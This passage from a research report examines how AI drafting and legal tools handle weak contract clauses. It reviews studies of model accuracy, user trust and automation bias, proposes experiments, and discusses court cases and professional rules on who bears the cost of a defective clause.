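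The case for copying is that drafting tools are supposed to follow their sources. A company that sets its tool to use the approved template doesn't want a new liability cap in every contract. The clause alone also doesn't show whether "paid" was a mistake or a deliberate choice by the seller's lawyer. If the instructions don't identify which side the user is on, leaving the word alone is reasonable.

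There is some evidence that models compensate for missing text. In the GDPR test, Das and colleagues gave GPT-5 passages from two retrievers. The passages from BM25 contained 86% of the claims in the reference answers, and those from E5 contained 65%. GPT-5's answers covered 78% of the reference claims with the BM25 passages and 69% with the E5 passages, a difference of nine percentage points, compared with 21 for the passages themselves.

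GPT-5 seems to have filled some of the gap from memory. The share of its claims that were correct but not supported by the passages rose from 1.6% to 8.6%, while wrong or unverifiable additions rose from 1.5% to 5.6%. So with poor passages, GPT-5 added about two wrong or unverifiable claims for every three correct ones. The GDPR is one of the best-known laws, and a model will know much less about a particular company's deals. Most importantly, a missing passage is a different problem from a misleading one, because it gives the model nothing to copy.

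Models can also fix faults when told to. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RCBSF* on privacy policies, merger agreements and other contracts with known risks. A small model from 2024 resolved 71% of the risks in one pass, and 80% when it repeatedly criticised and revised its own work. The researchers' own method resolved 84%. It uses one agent to list each risk with its location, the evidence and a suggested fix, another to rewrite the text, and a third to check the result.

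GPT-5 judged whether each risk was gone, so the figures share the weakness of other studies that use model judges. Still, if a small model can repair most faults on request, a leading one can probably do better. Even the best method left about one risk in six. More importantly, the models were asked to find and remove risks, which someone who asks a chatbot to "adapt this clause for my café" has not requested.

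Models asked only to answer from the sources sometimes repeat an error even when the source contains the correction. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on camping on state land and cited a case in which the court had struck the ban down. Ask Practical Law AI stated an abortion rule that the Supreme Court had abandoned. It cited articles about the change, including one whose title mentioned the overturning of Roe v. Wade. Weak contract clauses are rarely marked this clearly.

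Magesh and colleagues also saw Westlaw's tool repeat points from overruled cases without citing them. They suspect the software hides citations to cases that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, a feature meant to keep bad sources away from users also removed their best clue that something was wrong. A drafting tool could remove the same clue by hiding the clauses it drew on.

Those tools used older models, but newer ones also have trouble with outdated law. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, Meta AI and Perplexity on Indian contract law. They answered 80% to 100% of the questions on established rules correctly, but only 50% to 70% of those about a 2018 reform and related cases. The scores on the reform are rough because there were only ten questions about it. The researchers suspect that the large volume of older law outweighs the reform, though they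 could not confirm this from outside the systems. If they are right, a model's general knowledge could make a clause worse by pulling it towards wording that was standard before the law changed.

The LegalBenchmarks.ai drafting study suggests that models may also keep a doubtful term but warn about it. In a task that called for a 10% penalty, every AI tool reproduced the figure correctly, while one lawyer wrote 9%. Tools can also warn that a penalty may be unenforceable, as the New York example shows. A good junior lawyer would probably also follow the instruction and explain the risk. But the warning protects a non-expert only if they read it and act on it before they sign.

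On balance, the evidence suggests that models copy a weak source's flaws by default and repair them when asked. Repair seems most likely when the source lacks an exception that nearly every contract of that kind includes, since the model can recognise the gap without knowing much about the deal. It seems least likely for a choice like "paid", where the right answer depends on which side the user is on. This judgement rests on indirect evidence and could easily be wrong for the newest models.

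None of these studies gave a model a good clause and a weak one for the same task and compared the drafts. Magesh and colleagues mention a general test by Chen and colleagues (2024) that allowed for documents containing false information, but they consider its setting much simpler than legal work. Researchers could test this directly for contracts without much difficulty. They could take a request from ACORD, give the model a five-star clause, a three-star clause or no clause, and have lawyers rate the drafts without knowing which was which. They could then repeat the test with an instruction to fix any problems in the source. If the drafts based on three-star clauses were as good as the others, search quality would matter much less for people who use RAG tools than for people who copy clauses from a list.

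## Experiments with users: who notices a weak clause?

Experiments have tested how lay people respond to AI legal advice, how law students' contracts change when they draft with AI, and how readily people accept what software shows them. None of these experiments asked non-experts to choose between good and bad clauses, so the evidence on that choice is indirect.

### Lay people's confidence in AI advice

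In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) ran three online experiments with adults living in the UK. They wrote 18 questions based on posts to a Reddit legal advice forum, six each on traffic, planning and property law. ChatGPT-4o and a specialist lawyer each answered every question. In the first two experiments, participants read nine answers from each source and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on them.

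| Experiment | Participants | AI advice | Lawyers' advice | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.55 |
| 1, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| 2, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.37 |

The effect size is the average difference divided by how much that difference varied between participants. People who didn't know the source of the advice preferred the AI advice, and the second experiment found the same preference, though it was smaller. The evidence that revealing the source removes this preference is weaker, because the test for it only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

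The preference is half a point or less on a nine-point scale. Both kinds of advice averaged around 7, and participants were fairly confident about nearly everything they read. For someone worried about weak clauses, that may matter more than the preference.

In the third experiment, 110 people guessed who had written each answer. They could tell the two kinds apart, but not well. Given one of each, they would pick out the lawyer's about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

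Schneiders and colleagues don't know why people preferred the AI answers, which were shorter (124 words on average against 170) but harder to read by a standard measure. Participants may have mistaken complicated language for good advice. If so, people might also mistake a weak clause full of legal jargon for a good one.

The experiments tested advice rather than clauses, and nobody checked whether the advice was accurate, so participants may have been right to prefer the AI. One question did concern a contract. A landlord had told a tenant that a dog was fine, but the lease banned pets. ChatGPT answered that the spoken promise might override the ban if the tenant could prove it. The lawyer added that the lease might also require any change to be in writing, and that the UK Supreme Court had upheld such clauses. A tenant who read only ChatGPT's answer would have no reason to check the lease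 for a clause requiring written changes.

An AI tool's stated confidence doesn't help much either. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* tested three chatbots on Indian contract law. The rate of wrong verdicts given with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10 was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT.

### Contracts drafted by law students

Law students know more about law than most café owners but lack a specialist's experience. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI help with legal work. Each of 59 law students did four tasks and could use GPT-4 for two of them. One task was to draft a plain-English contract of at most two pages between a homeowner and a housepainter. The students first watched about two hours of training videos, and the professors graded the work without knowing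 who had used AI.

| Task | Grade without GPT-4 | Grade with GPT-4 | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | 24% |
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | 32% |
| Employee handbook | 3.20 | 3.26 | 21% |
| Client memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | 12% |

Only the contract improved by a statistically significant amount, about two-thirds of the difference between a B and a B+. Testing four tasks makes a false positive more likely, but the result remains significant after a standard correction for this.

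The weakest students gained most from GPT-4. Choi and colleagues measured skill by each student's grade on another task. Without GPT-4, a student who scored one grade point higher on that task typically scored 0.56 points higher on the contract. With GPT-4, the advantage shrank to 0.19. This is encouraging for non-experts, who might gain even more. However, the students received the main terms of the deal in advance, whereas a café owner would have to know which terms to ask for.

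*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), a larger trial of newer tools, compared students working without AI, with a legal RAG tool called Vincent AI, and with OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering. Each of the 127 students did two tasks under each condition, according to *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025). Two law firms and two law schools paid for the trial, and the tools' makers provided free access but no money.

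Both tools, o1-preview and Vincent AI, improved students' work on four of the six tasks. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the gains from the draft paper as 10% to 28% for o1-preview and 8% to 15% for Vincent AI. Students also finished five tasks faster, by 12% to 28% with o1-preview and 14% to 37% with Vincent AI. The published version of the paper reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% on those five tasks.

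But the quality gains did not extend to the trial's only contract, an NDA, even though the older GPT-4 had helped most with contract drafting. This may be because NDAs are so standardised that the students without AI had less room to go wrong. The trial may also have missed a modest gain, since only about 42 students wrote the NDA under each condition. One short contract in each trial is too little evidence to say whether AI generally improves contracts.

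Few of the students' assignments contained hallucinations. LawNext reports 3 in work done with Vincent AI and 11 in work done with o1-preview, out of roughly 254 assignments for each tool. Students using Vincent AI had about as many as students without AI. However, counting hallucinations would not detect a weak clause. The two trials graded finished work and did not track how students handled particular faults.

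AI may also make good drafts worse. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a trial by Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz with about 100 law students. Those who used AI to summarise a legal rule did 50% to 70% better than those who didn't, and they later wrote better memos without AI. All the students then used AI to revise their own memos. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse. The students had only 20 minutes to revise and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a post by a consultant who had commented on the paper.

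Luck in the grading could explain part of this pattern. Memos that scored well partly because the grader was generous would tend to score lower the second time, even if the revision changed nothing. The trial had no group that revised without AI, which would have shown how much of the decline was due to luck. If the effect is real, a user who asks a chatbot to improve a five-star precedent could end up with a worse clause and not notice.

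All three trials used models that are now out of date, and current ones would probably help more. The participants were law students, so the trials don't show how practising lawyers or business owners would perform.

### Trust in the first result

People who can't judge a result's quality may rely on its position instead. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eye movements of students using Google to answer ten questions, such as where New York's tallest mountain is. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more often.

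The first result might simply have been better. To test this, the researchers secretly varied the order of results for a second group of 22 students, none of whom suspected anything. Some saw Google's normal ranking, some saw the top two results swapped, and some saw the whole page in reverse.

The average click was at position 2.66 with the normal ranking and 4.03 with the reversed ranking. If students had kept choosing the same results on a page of ten, the average would have moved to 8.34 (11 − 2.66), but it moved only about a quarter of that distance. Position clearly influenced them, although some of Google's lower results may also have been good enough to answer the question. *In Google we trust*, a later paper by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues from the same group, concluded that students' choices strongly favoured higher links even when the descriptions were less relevant.

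*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, by Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 German students and found a weaker effect. Google's top result received about 80% of first clicks in its normal place, 55% when moved to second place and 50% at the bottom of the page. In the statistical analysis, relevance influenced clicks more than position did.

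The students in the German study rated the relevance of each result themselves, so the study shows that people choose what looks relevant to them, even if it is further down. Most of them studied library science or related subjects, and the tasks had answers they could recognise, such as the homepage of a television chef. A business owner looking for a liability cap can recognise one, but may find a three-star cap just as relevant as a five-star one. Only the ranking would then distinguish the two, so position should matter more than it did in the German study. This is an inference, because both experiments used web pages rather than clauses.

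RAG tools and chatbots may strengthen the effect by giving one answer instead of ten links. Search engines already do something similar with featured snippets, the short answers they place above the results. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) cites research in which inaccurate snippets significantly affected what people found credible. Misplaced trust was also a recurring theme in workshops for *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), where one participant said of AI output that "we take it as truth". Workshop comments are consistent with the snippet research, but they are weaker evidence than observed behaviour.

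### Accepting what the software suggests

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on software even when other information contradicts it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the classic experiment, which used a simple flight simulator. Eighty students had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced each event and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always accurate.

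The aid gave no alert for six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For six other events, the aid gave wrong instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Only one student with the aid followed none of them, while 23% followed all six.

They did this even though they estimated, on average, that the aid caught only 81% of events, when it actually caught 94%. So telling users that AI makes mistakes may not be enough, because these students knew the aid made mistakes and still followed it.

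Even so, the aid improved their overall performance:

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent or wrong | 12 | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

If students had kept behaving this way, the aid would have done more harm than good once it failed on more than about 20% of events, though people would probably trust a worse aid less. The abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which seems to be the published version, emphasises that students without the aid did better. That is true of the 12 events where the aid failed, but not of all events combined.

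Both errors have equivalents in drafting. A user may fail to notice a missing fraud exception because the tool didn't mention it, or accept the word "paid" even though the payment schedule shows that most of the price is due later. Adding a second person may not reduce these errors, since Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made both kinds as often as people working alone.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a more recent randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Correcting a contract clause takes much more work than correcting a label, especially for someone who must first learn what the clause should contain.

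However, automation bias explains only part of the problem with weak clauses. The students in the simulator had accurate gauges they could have checked. A lawyer reviewing a familiar type of contract also has the means to check it, and the main risk is that the lawyer won't look closely. A café owner has no reliable way to check a clause. If the owner would read it twice and still think it was fine, telling them to be more careful will achieve little.

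### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave non-experts several clauses of known quality and recorded which ones they used, and none planted defects in a contract to see whether reviewers caught them. An experiment could test both behaviors fairly directly.

Researchers could recruit business owners, lawyers from other fields and contract specialists. Each participant would read about a deal, including which side they were on, and then see five clauses in random order from a dataset like ACORD. Several lawyers would rate the clauses for that deal beforehand, but participants would not see the ratings. Participants could choose one clause or reject them all, since rejecting them all is sometimes the right choice.

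Random order matters because good clauses normally tend to rank higher, which makes it hard to tell whether users recognise quality or just trust the ranking. A simple model separates the two. Among participants who choose a clause, the chance that they choose clause *i* is proportional to:

exp(a × starsᵢ − b × positionᵢ)

Here a measures how well people recognise quality, and b measures how strongly they favour the top of the list. If a is zero and each step down the list halves a clause's chances, the first clause is chosen 52% of the time, however bad it is. If a is instead high enough that each extra star doubles a clause's chances, a five-star clause in third place is as likely to be chosen as a three-star clause in first. Comparing a between business owners and specialists would show how much expertise helps.

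Participants would then adapt their clause with an AI assistant, and lawyers would grade the final drafts without knowing which clause each person had started from. Grading the final drafts is essential because a poor choice of clause does little harm if the assistant repairs it. Some participants should also write their own search queries, because non-experts' wording may affect what the tool finds.

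To test whether users notice the planted defects, a separate group would review a finished contract containing defects such as a cap at the amount "paid" and a reference to a section that doesn't exist. Others would review a clean version, because otherwise a reviewer who objected to every clause would appear to have a perfect score.

The first part would be cheap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 35% in the share of people who choose a weak clause, researchers would need about 170 people per group. Schneiders and colleagues paid participants £9 an hour for sessions of about 15 minutes. At that rate, two groups of lay people would cost under £800, plus the recruitment platform's fees. Specialists would cost more, and so would the drafting. Choi and colleagues, whose students each received $300 for an average of nearly eight hours of work, estimated that a much larger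 sample would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### Compared with a template or no written contract

Even if the experiment showed that non-experts often choose weak clauses, defenders of AI tools could reply that these clauses are still better than a free template or no written contract, which is what many users would otherwise have.

The housepainter contract offers some support, since students wrote better contracts with GPT-4 than without it, and the weakest gained most. But the comparison was with law students drafting without AI, who had the main terms in front of them. None of the trials included a template group, so they don't show how GPT-4 would compare with a decent template. Somebody may have checked a template once for everyone, although Adams's experience with company templates suggests that this often goes badly. Unlike an AI tool, a template can't adapt to the user's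 deal.

A weak clause can be better or worse than no clause, depending on the clause and which side the user is on. In many legal systems, an unwritten agreement can be binding, and general contract law fills many of the gaps. In the earlier example, the buyer lost 80,000 and a cap at the amount "paid" limited recovery to 10,000. If the contract had not mentioned liability, the buyer could in principle have claimed the full 80,000, and so would have been much better off with no cap. For the seller, even a badly written cap may be better than unlimited liability.

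Written terms are more clearly useful for basic matters such as the price, the work and the deadline. The landlord had agreed to the tenant's dog in conversation, but the tenant might struggle to prove it. For a small job, a short record of what the parties agreed may protect both better than a long document with a liability cap that neither understands.

The comparison also depends on how many users would otherwise have hired a lawyer. Suppose a tool makes a contract one point better for people who would have used a template, and two points worse for people who would have hired a lawyer. Users gain on average if fewer than a third would have hired a lawyer. In the JUSTICE survey, people who used chatbots for a dispute were less likely than others to have sought a solicitor's advice. This could mean that chatbots replace lawyers, or that people who can't afford a lawyer turn to chatbots.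 To find out which, researchers would have to give some people access to a tool at random and compare how many in each group hired a lawyer.

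## Court cases and professional rules: who bears the cost of a bad clause

If someone signs a contract with a weak clause, a court will normally enforce the clause, and the signer bears the loss. Most exceptions cover clauses that are unclear, unlawful or obviously mistaken, and a liability cap at the amount "paid" is usually none of these.

### What a court can do about a defective clause

The law starts from a duty to read, so a signature binds people even to terms they didn't read or understand. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a leading English case, Harriet L'Estrange bought a cigarette machine for her café in Wales and signed the order form without reading the small print. The machine didn't work properly, but she lost because the form excluded any warranty not stated in it. Later laws require many exclusions of this kind to be reasonable, but the basic rule survives. The rule is even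 harder to escape for someone who supplied the contract, because a café owner whose own chatbot wrote the clause can't complain that the other side hid it.

*Contracts & Artificial Intelligence*, an article by the Ontario law firm TC Walker Lawyers, explains that an agreement with the usual elements of a contract, such as offer and acceptance, can bind the parties even if AI helped to make it.

If the wording has two plausible meanings, a court may choose the one that is worse for the party who drafted it. Janzen, in *When AI Becomes a Drafter of Contracts*, asks who the drafter is when AI wrote the text, and found no court ruling on the question. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, suggests an answer by applying the rule to whoever "supplies the words", which would usually be the person who brought the AI's draft to the deal. Suppose a buyer supplies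 a cap at the amount "paid or payable", and the parties later disagree over whether "payable" includes instalments that aren't due yet. The buyer could lose that dispute because it supplied the wording, even though it was the better clause.

Courts can also refuse to enforce a term, or delete part of it. In *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019), a contract barred a recruiter from being "interested" in a competing business for six months after leaving, which would have ruled out owning even a few shares. The UK Supreme Court deleted the words "or interested" and enforced the rest. It could do this only because it didn't need to add any words. If a ban on competing lasts ten years when one year would be reasonable, there may be no words a court can delete to fix it, and the employer loses the whole ban. A Wisconsin statute goes further and voids the entire restriction if any part of it is unreasonable.

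Courts in the European Union generally delete an unfair term from a consumer contract without replacing it with a milder one. A shop that uses an extremely broad disclaimer, like those the models often wrote in Narayanan and Singh's tests, could therefore end up with no disclaimer.

Courts can fix obvious slips more easily. In *Fitzgerald v Masters* (1956), a contract for land adopted standard conditions so far as they were "inconsistent" with the rest of the contract. Read literally, the clause brought in only the conditions that contradicted the deal, so the High Court of Australia read the word as "consistent". The Federal Court of Australia cited the case in 2026 when it used interpretation to resolve drafting problems in a deed whose terms it had no power to vary.

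| Defect | What a court will probably do |
|---|---|
| Cap at the amount "paid" | Enforce it |
| Cap without the usual exceptions | Enforce it, unless a law requires the exceptions |
| Unclear meaning of "payable" | Choose a meaning, perhaps the one worse for whoever supplied the word |
| Ban on competing that is too wide | Delete the excess if possible, or refuse to enforce the ban |
| Reference to the wrong section | Correct it if the right section is obvious |

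A lay reader is least likely to notice the first two defects, and a court can do the least about them.

### Two mistakes by lawyers, and only one rescue

The next two cases show how much a few careless words can cost and when a court will help, though neither involved AI. HSF Kramer's *A $100 Million Drafting Mistake?* (2026) describes the first, *FX Group Holdings v Perpetual Trustee*, which the Supreme Court of New South Wales decided in 2025. A private equity firm sold its stake in Pepperstone, a currency-trading platform, to a company run by a Ms Lock, and lent the company about A$150 million to pay for it. The buyer would repay the loan out of Pepperstone's dividends and, for four years, would also pay the firm half of any returns above A$25 million.

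A short document, the heads of agreement, set out this plan. The lawyers' full contract defined the returns to include dividends "to the extent retained by the Purchaser following repayment" of the loan. Lock argued that this phrase excluded the dividends used for repayment, and that another part of the contract subtracted the repayments a second time.

Suppose the dividends came to 500 million and the loan repayments, with interest, to 210 million. Ignoring costs, the sellers' share is:

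- repayments subtracted once: (500 − 210 − 25) / 2 = 132.5 million
- repayments subtracted twice: (500 − 210 − 210 − 25) / 2 = 27.5 million

The difference is 105 million. Justice Rees considered both readings possible, and seems to have thought that the words favoured Lock at first sight. The judge relied on the heads of agreement and the purpose of the deal to decide between them, because the parties probably did not mean to count the same loan twice. FX News Group's *Pepperstone owners ordered to pay A$96M to CPE Capital* reports that in March 2026 the judge ordered the buyer to pay A$96.9 million plus interest, and that the buyer had appealed.

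If interpretation had failed, Rees would have ordered rectification, which corrects a document so that it records what the parties actually agreed. The sellers could show that Lock had shared their understanding at signing. Failing that, they could have argued that Lock knew of their mistake and took advantage of it.

A non-expert user will often have trouble proving either. The sellers had the heads of agreement and other documents from the time, while a café owner who asked a chatbot for "a standard supply contract" may have only the contract itself. The bigger problem is that there may be no earlier agreement to restore. Rectification corrects a document that failed to record what the parties agreed, and if neither side ever thought about unpaid instalments, the word "paid" doesn't misstate their deal.

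In *Wood v Capita* (2017), the buyer of an insurance broker bore the loss from a gap in its contract. A clause required the sellers to cover certain losses from mis-selling that followed claims or complaints to the authorities. The broker's own staff then raised concerns, and the company reported itself to the regulator. Compensating customers cost about £2.4 million. The UK Supreme Court held that the clause didn't cover this because no customer had complained, and that improving a poor bargain was not the court's job. Anyone comparing indemnities could have taken the clause for a good one because it was long and covered the right subject, but it omitted one way the loss could arise.

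### What AI did in recent disputes

No reported judgment seems to have depended on a contract clause that AI wrote or retrieved yet. The closest cases involve advice, company documents and a wedding.

On 10 July 2026 the Supreme Court of New South Wales decided a dispute between the owners of Lanmar, a defence consulting firm with about 40 employees. Its directors, Martin Drebber, Peter O'Connor and Drew Landes, each controlled a third of the shares. Drebber and O'Connor thought Landes was contributing too little and asked ChatGPT what to do. According to Cole and Cooper's *When artificial intelligence and the law collide*, ChatGPT generated a document called "HR problem resolution" that treated Landes as an employee. Its steps included diverting business to companies that did not involve Landes, which could have breached the directors' own duties, and eventually reducing Landes to a passive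 shareholder.

According to *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm* (So, 2026), Landes objected in writing that he was a director, not staff. The other two carried on, excluding him from a large defence tender, telling the company's bankers not to speak to him, and stopping the expected dividends. The judge, Ashley Black, found this was oppression, which in Australian company law means commercially unfair treatment of a shareholder. Black wrote that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser" on Australian corporate law.

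ChatGPT's plan was organised and on topic, but it addressed employment law when the problem was one of company law. A well-drafted clause for the wrong kind of deal has the same fault. However, ChatGPT drafted little or nothing with legal force. Black only surmised that O'Connor might have used it for one company resolution, because the text said "he or she" although all the directors were men.

It is also unclear how much of the damage ChatGPT caused. Before consulting it, one of the two directors had texted the other that Landes "needs to go". Cole and Cooper call the treatment of Landes as an employee the ultimate catalyst for the dispute. They argue that with legal advice the directors might have made a reasonable offer for the shares, which could have cured the oppression. This is plausible, but they have an interest in saying so because their firm sells that kind of advice. Black rejected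 both sides' valuations of the company and so could not order a buyout at a fair price. Instead, a receiver will sell all the shares on the open market, so although Landes won, he will lose his stake along with the others.

In a Delaware case from March 2026, the games company Krafton had used ChatGPT for tactics in a dispute over an existing contract. Krafton had bought a studio and owed its former owners an extra payment if the studio did well. According to eDiscovery Today (2026), Krafton followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations over the next month. Krafton's chief executive also had the chatbot write a public message to fans, which backfired (Fortune, 2026). The court found that Krafton had wrongly removed the studio's leaders. It reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the period for earning the payment.

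The chat logs became evidence against Krafton, and Alston & Bird's *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You* notes that they were central to showing a deliberate breach. In a dispute over drafting, a user might cite their prompts to prove what a clause was supposed to mean, but the other side could use the same logs to show that the user had noticed a problem with the clause and signed anyway.

The closest case to one about a defective clause is a Dutch ruling of January 2026. A couple in Zwolle asked a friend to conduct their wedding and keep it light-hearted. Dutch law requires the couple to declare that they accept each other as spouses and will fulfil the legal duties of marriage. In the text for the ceremony, the friend instead asked whether they would laugh together and keep "teasing each other" (The Independent, *ChatGPT marriage vows ruled invalid in the Netherlands, court rules*).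 The court held that no marriage had taken place and ordered the city to strike out the certificate. The couple argued that they were not responsible for the mistake, but the judges said they could not disregard the statute, according to the translation in BUREN's *オランダ判例速報* (2026).

The court found that ChatGPT had written the text. The couple deny this in NL Times' *Couple denies using ChatGPT for wedding ceremony after court annuls marriage* (2026), and say the friend wrote it and only asked ChatGPT whether it was legally valid. If they are right, ChatGPT failed to catch a mistake in the friend's text. The city's registrar, who was there to supervise, missed it too. When a wedding guest asked whether the couple should repeat their vows, the registrar said it was fine. The mistake came to light only because another official later listened to a recording.

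Wills could produce similar cases, though the warnings so far come from law firms, not judgments. New Jersey accepts some unwitnessed wills if the important parts are in the person's own handwriting, and Cole Schotz's *The Risks of Using Artificial Intelligence to Draft Wills and Testamentary Devices* points out that an AI-generated document can't qualify. The Australian firm Maddocks warns that faulty witnessing instructions could lead a court to reject a will. The person who used the chatbot will be dead by then, so their family will have to deal with the consequences.

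### Why counts of fake citations say little about clauses

The AI error that courts report most often is a citation to a case that doesn't exist. New York state judges dealt with fake citations, quotes and similar false information in at least 13 cases in a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). Six involved people without lawyers, and not all of them admitted using AI. Researcher Damien Charlotin's worldwide database lists more than a thousand such decisions.

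These figures are incomplete even as counts of bad court papers. Slaw's *Generative AI and Self-Represented Litigants in Canada* (2025) explains that some judges who spot a fake case never mention it in a published decision. Judges may also miss subtler errors, such as a real case cited for something it didn't decide.

*Torres v Spraker* (2026) illustrates another gap, because a check for invented cases would have found nothing in the AI-drafted papers. The decision came from the Supreme Court in Montgomery County, New York, which is a trial court despite its name. Jose and Aidria Torres, who had no lawyer, admitted using AI to draft the documents they filed, including requests to change their complaint and to reopen earlier rulings. These were court papers, not a contract, and they cited no cases, relying only on statutes and the couple's own arguments about them. Justice Slezak still objected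 that AI is not legal authority and can't replace legal research. The judge's description of AI as limited to a fixed dataset is out of date for chatbots that search the web, but the objection doesn't depend on that description.

An AI-drafted document can have serious omissions even if it cites no invented sources. In a Dutch exercise described in HAN's *Casus consumentenrecht*, five lay people used ChatGPT to draft a summons, the document that starts a lawsuit. The best summons contained only 6 of the 14 elements that the law requires. A judge can check a summons against those 14 elements, but the parties to a contract usually have no similar list for a liability cap.

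Fake citations also come to light quickly. The other side has a reason to look up each case, and this takes minutes. A weak clause has to get through several more stages before anyone outside the deal hears of it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10,000 signed contracts contain a weak liability cap. In 2% of them something goes wrong that makes the cap matter, 10% of those lead to a lawsuit, and 5% of the lawsuits end in a published judgment. The expected number of published judgments is

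10,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 1

That judgment may not mention AI, because a court interpreting a clause seldom needs to know what software produced it. It may also come years later. HSF Kramer notes that a mistake in a payment clause often goes unnoticed until someone thinks a payment is due, which can be months or years after signing. Most contracts drafted with today's tools are too recent to have reached this stage.

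The same example also supports a less worried view, because the cap never mattered in 9,800 of the 10,000 contracts. Weak clauses may be common and mostly harmless. The lack of court cases is as consistent with that as with the view of Aabid Farouk, a lawyer quoted in *Why AI-drafted contracts are creating new risks for legal leaders* (Robbie, 2026), who thinks AI-drafted contracts may do more damage than fake citations.

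### When a lawyer used the tool

A lawyer who gives a client a bad clause is responsible for it, even if another person or an AI tool wrote the first draft. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies the existing professional rules to generative AI. Lawyers must understand the tool's limits reasonably well, protect confidential information, supervise colleagues who use it and charge fairly. They must also check its output, and how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory because each state makes and enforces its own rules.

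In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not reread every one if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller sample and found it accurate. Relying on a sample is sensible for summaries, but it would be risky for choosing clauses. The best system in the ACORD tests did well on some requests and badly on others, so a good result on termination clauses is weak evidence of how a tool will do on indemnities. A divorce lawyer testing the tool on software licences also might not recognise a bad result.

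Australian regulators are more cautious. In a joint statement in December 2024, the regulators in New South Wales, Victoria and Western Australia advised lawyers to keep AI for lower-risk work that is easy to verify. Their examples of higher-risk work include analysing an unfamiliar area of law.

Many of the stricter rules cover only court documents. A guide issued by New York's courts in October 2026 doesn't require lawyers to disclose that they used AI but does require them to verify every citation, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026). In New South Wales, the Supreme Court's Practice Note SC Gen 23 bars using generative AI to write affidavits and witness statements. Courts make these rules to protect their own proceedings, and they don't see a contract until there is a dispute over it.

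The client's main protection is a negligence claim, backed in many places by the lawyer's insurance. The client must show that a competent lawyer would have done better and that the mistake caused the loss. This is easier to show when the contract lacks a fraud exception than when it includes a cap that the other side might have insisted on anyway.

### When the vendor supplied the clause

Vendors limit their liability with disclaimers and caps. OpenAI's standard consumer terms outside Europe, for example, have capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. A user of the free version who lost 70,000 because a clause capped liability at the amount "paid" would face a similar cap, of $100, when trying to recover the loss from OpenAI. Consumer law may override some of these limits, but it gives less protection to a café owner buying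 software for the business.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision that TC Walker Lawyers cites, a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The decision is sometimes taken as a sign that companies are responsible for what their chatbots say, but it may not extend to drafting tools. Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's prices to its own customer, while a drafting tool gives the user text for a deal with somebody else, under terms that tell the user to check it.

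Another possible limit is the rule in American states that only licensed lawyers may practise law. Companies have long been able to sell standard contracts, but O'Neal explains in *Pro Se Filings On the Rise with AI, LLM Support* that they can't claim to advise an individual customer. Software that fills in a form is somewhere between selling a standard contract and giving advice. In *Janson v. LegalZoom* (2011), a federal judge in Missouri let a claim proceed against a company that turned customers' answers into finished documents, and the parties then settled. Texas exempts legal software with a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice.

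Other countries restrict contract drafting less. In England, drafting an ordinary commercial contract doesn't require a licence. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that an online contract generator was not providing legal services, because it assembled standard text from a questionnaire and did not examine anyone's individual case. A chatbot that discusses the user's own deal looks much more like an adviser, so the German ruling may not cover it.

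DoNotPay, which called itself a robot lawyer, agreed to pay $193,000 to settle a false advertising case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission. The agency said the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. A vendor that doesn't claim its output is that good avoids this kind of case, even if its clauses are bad.

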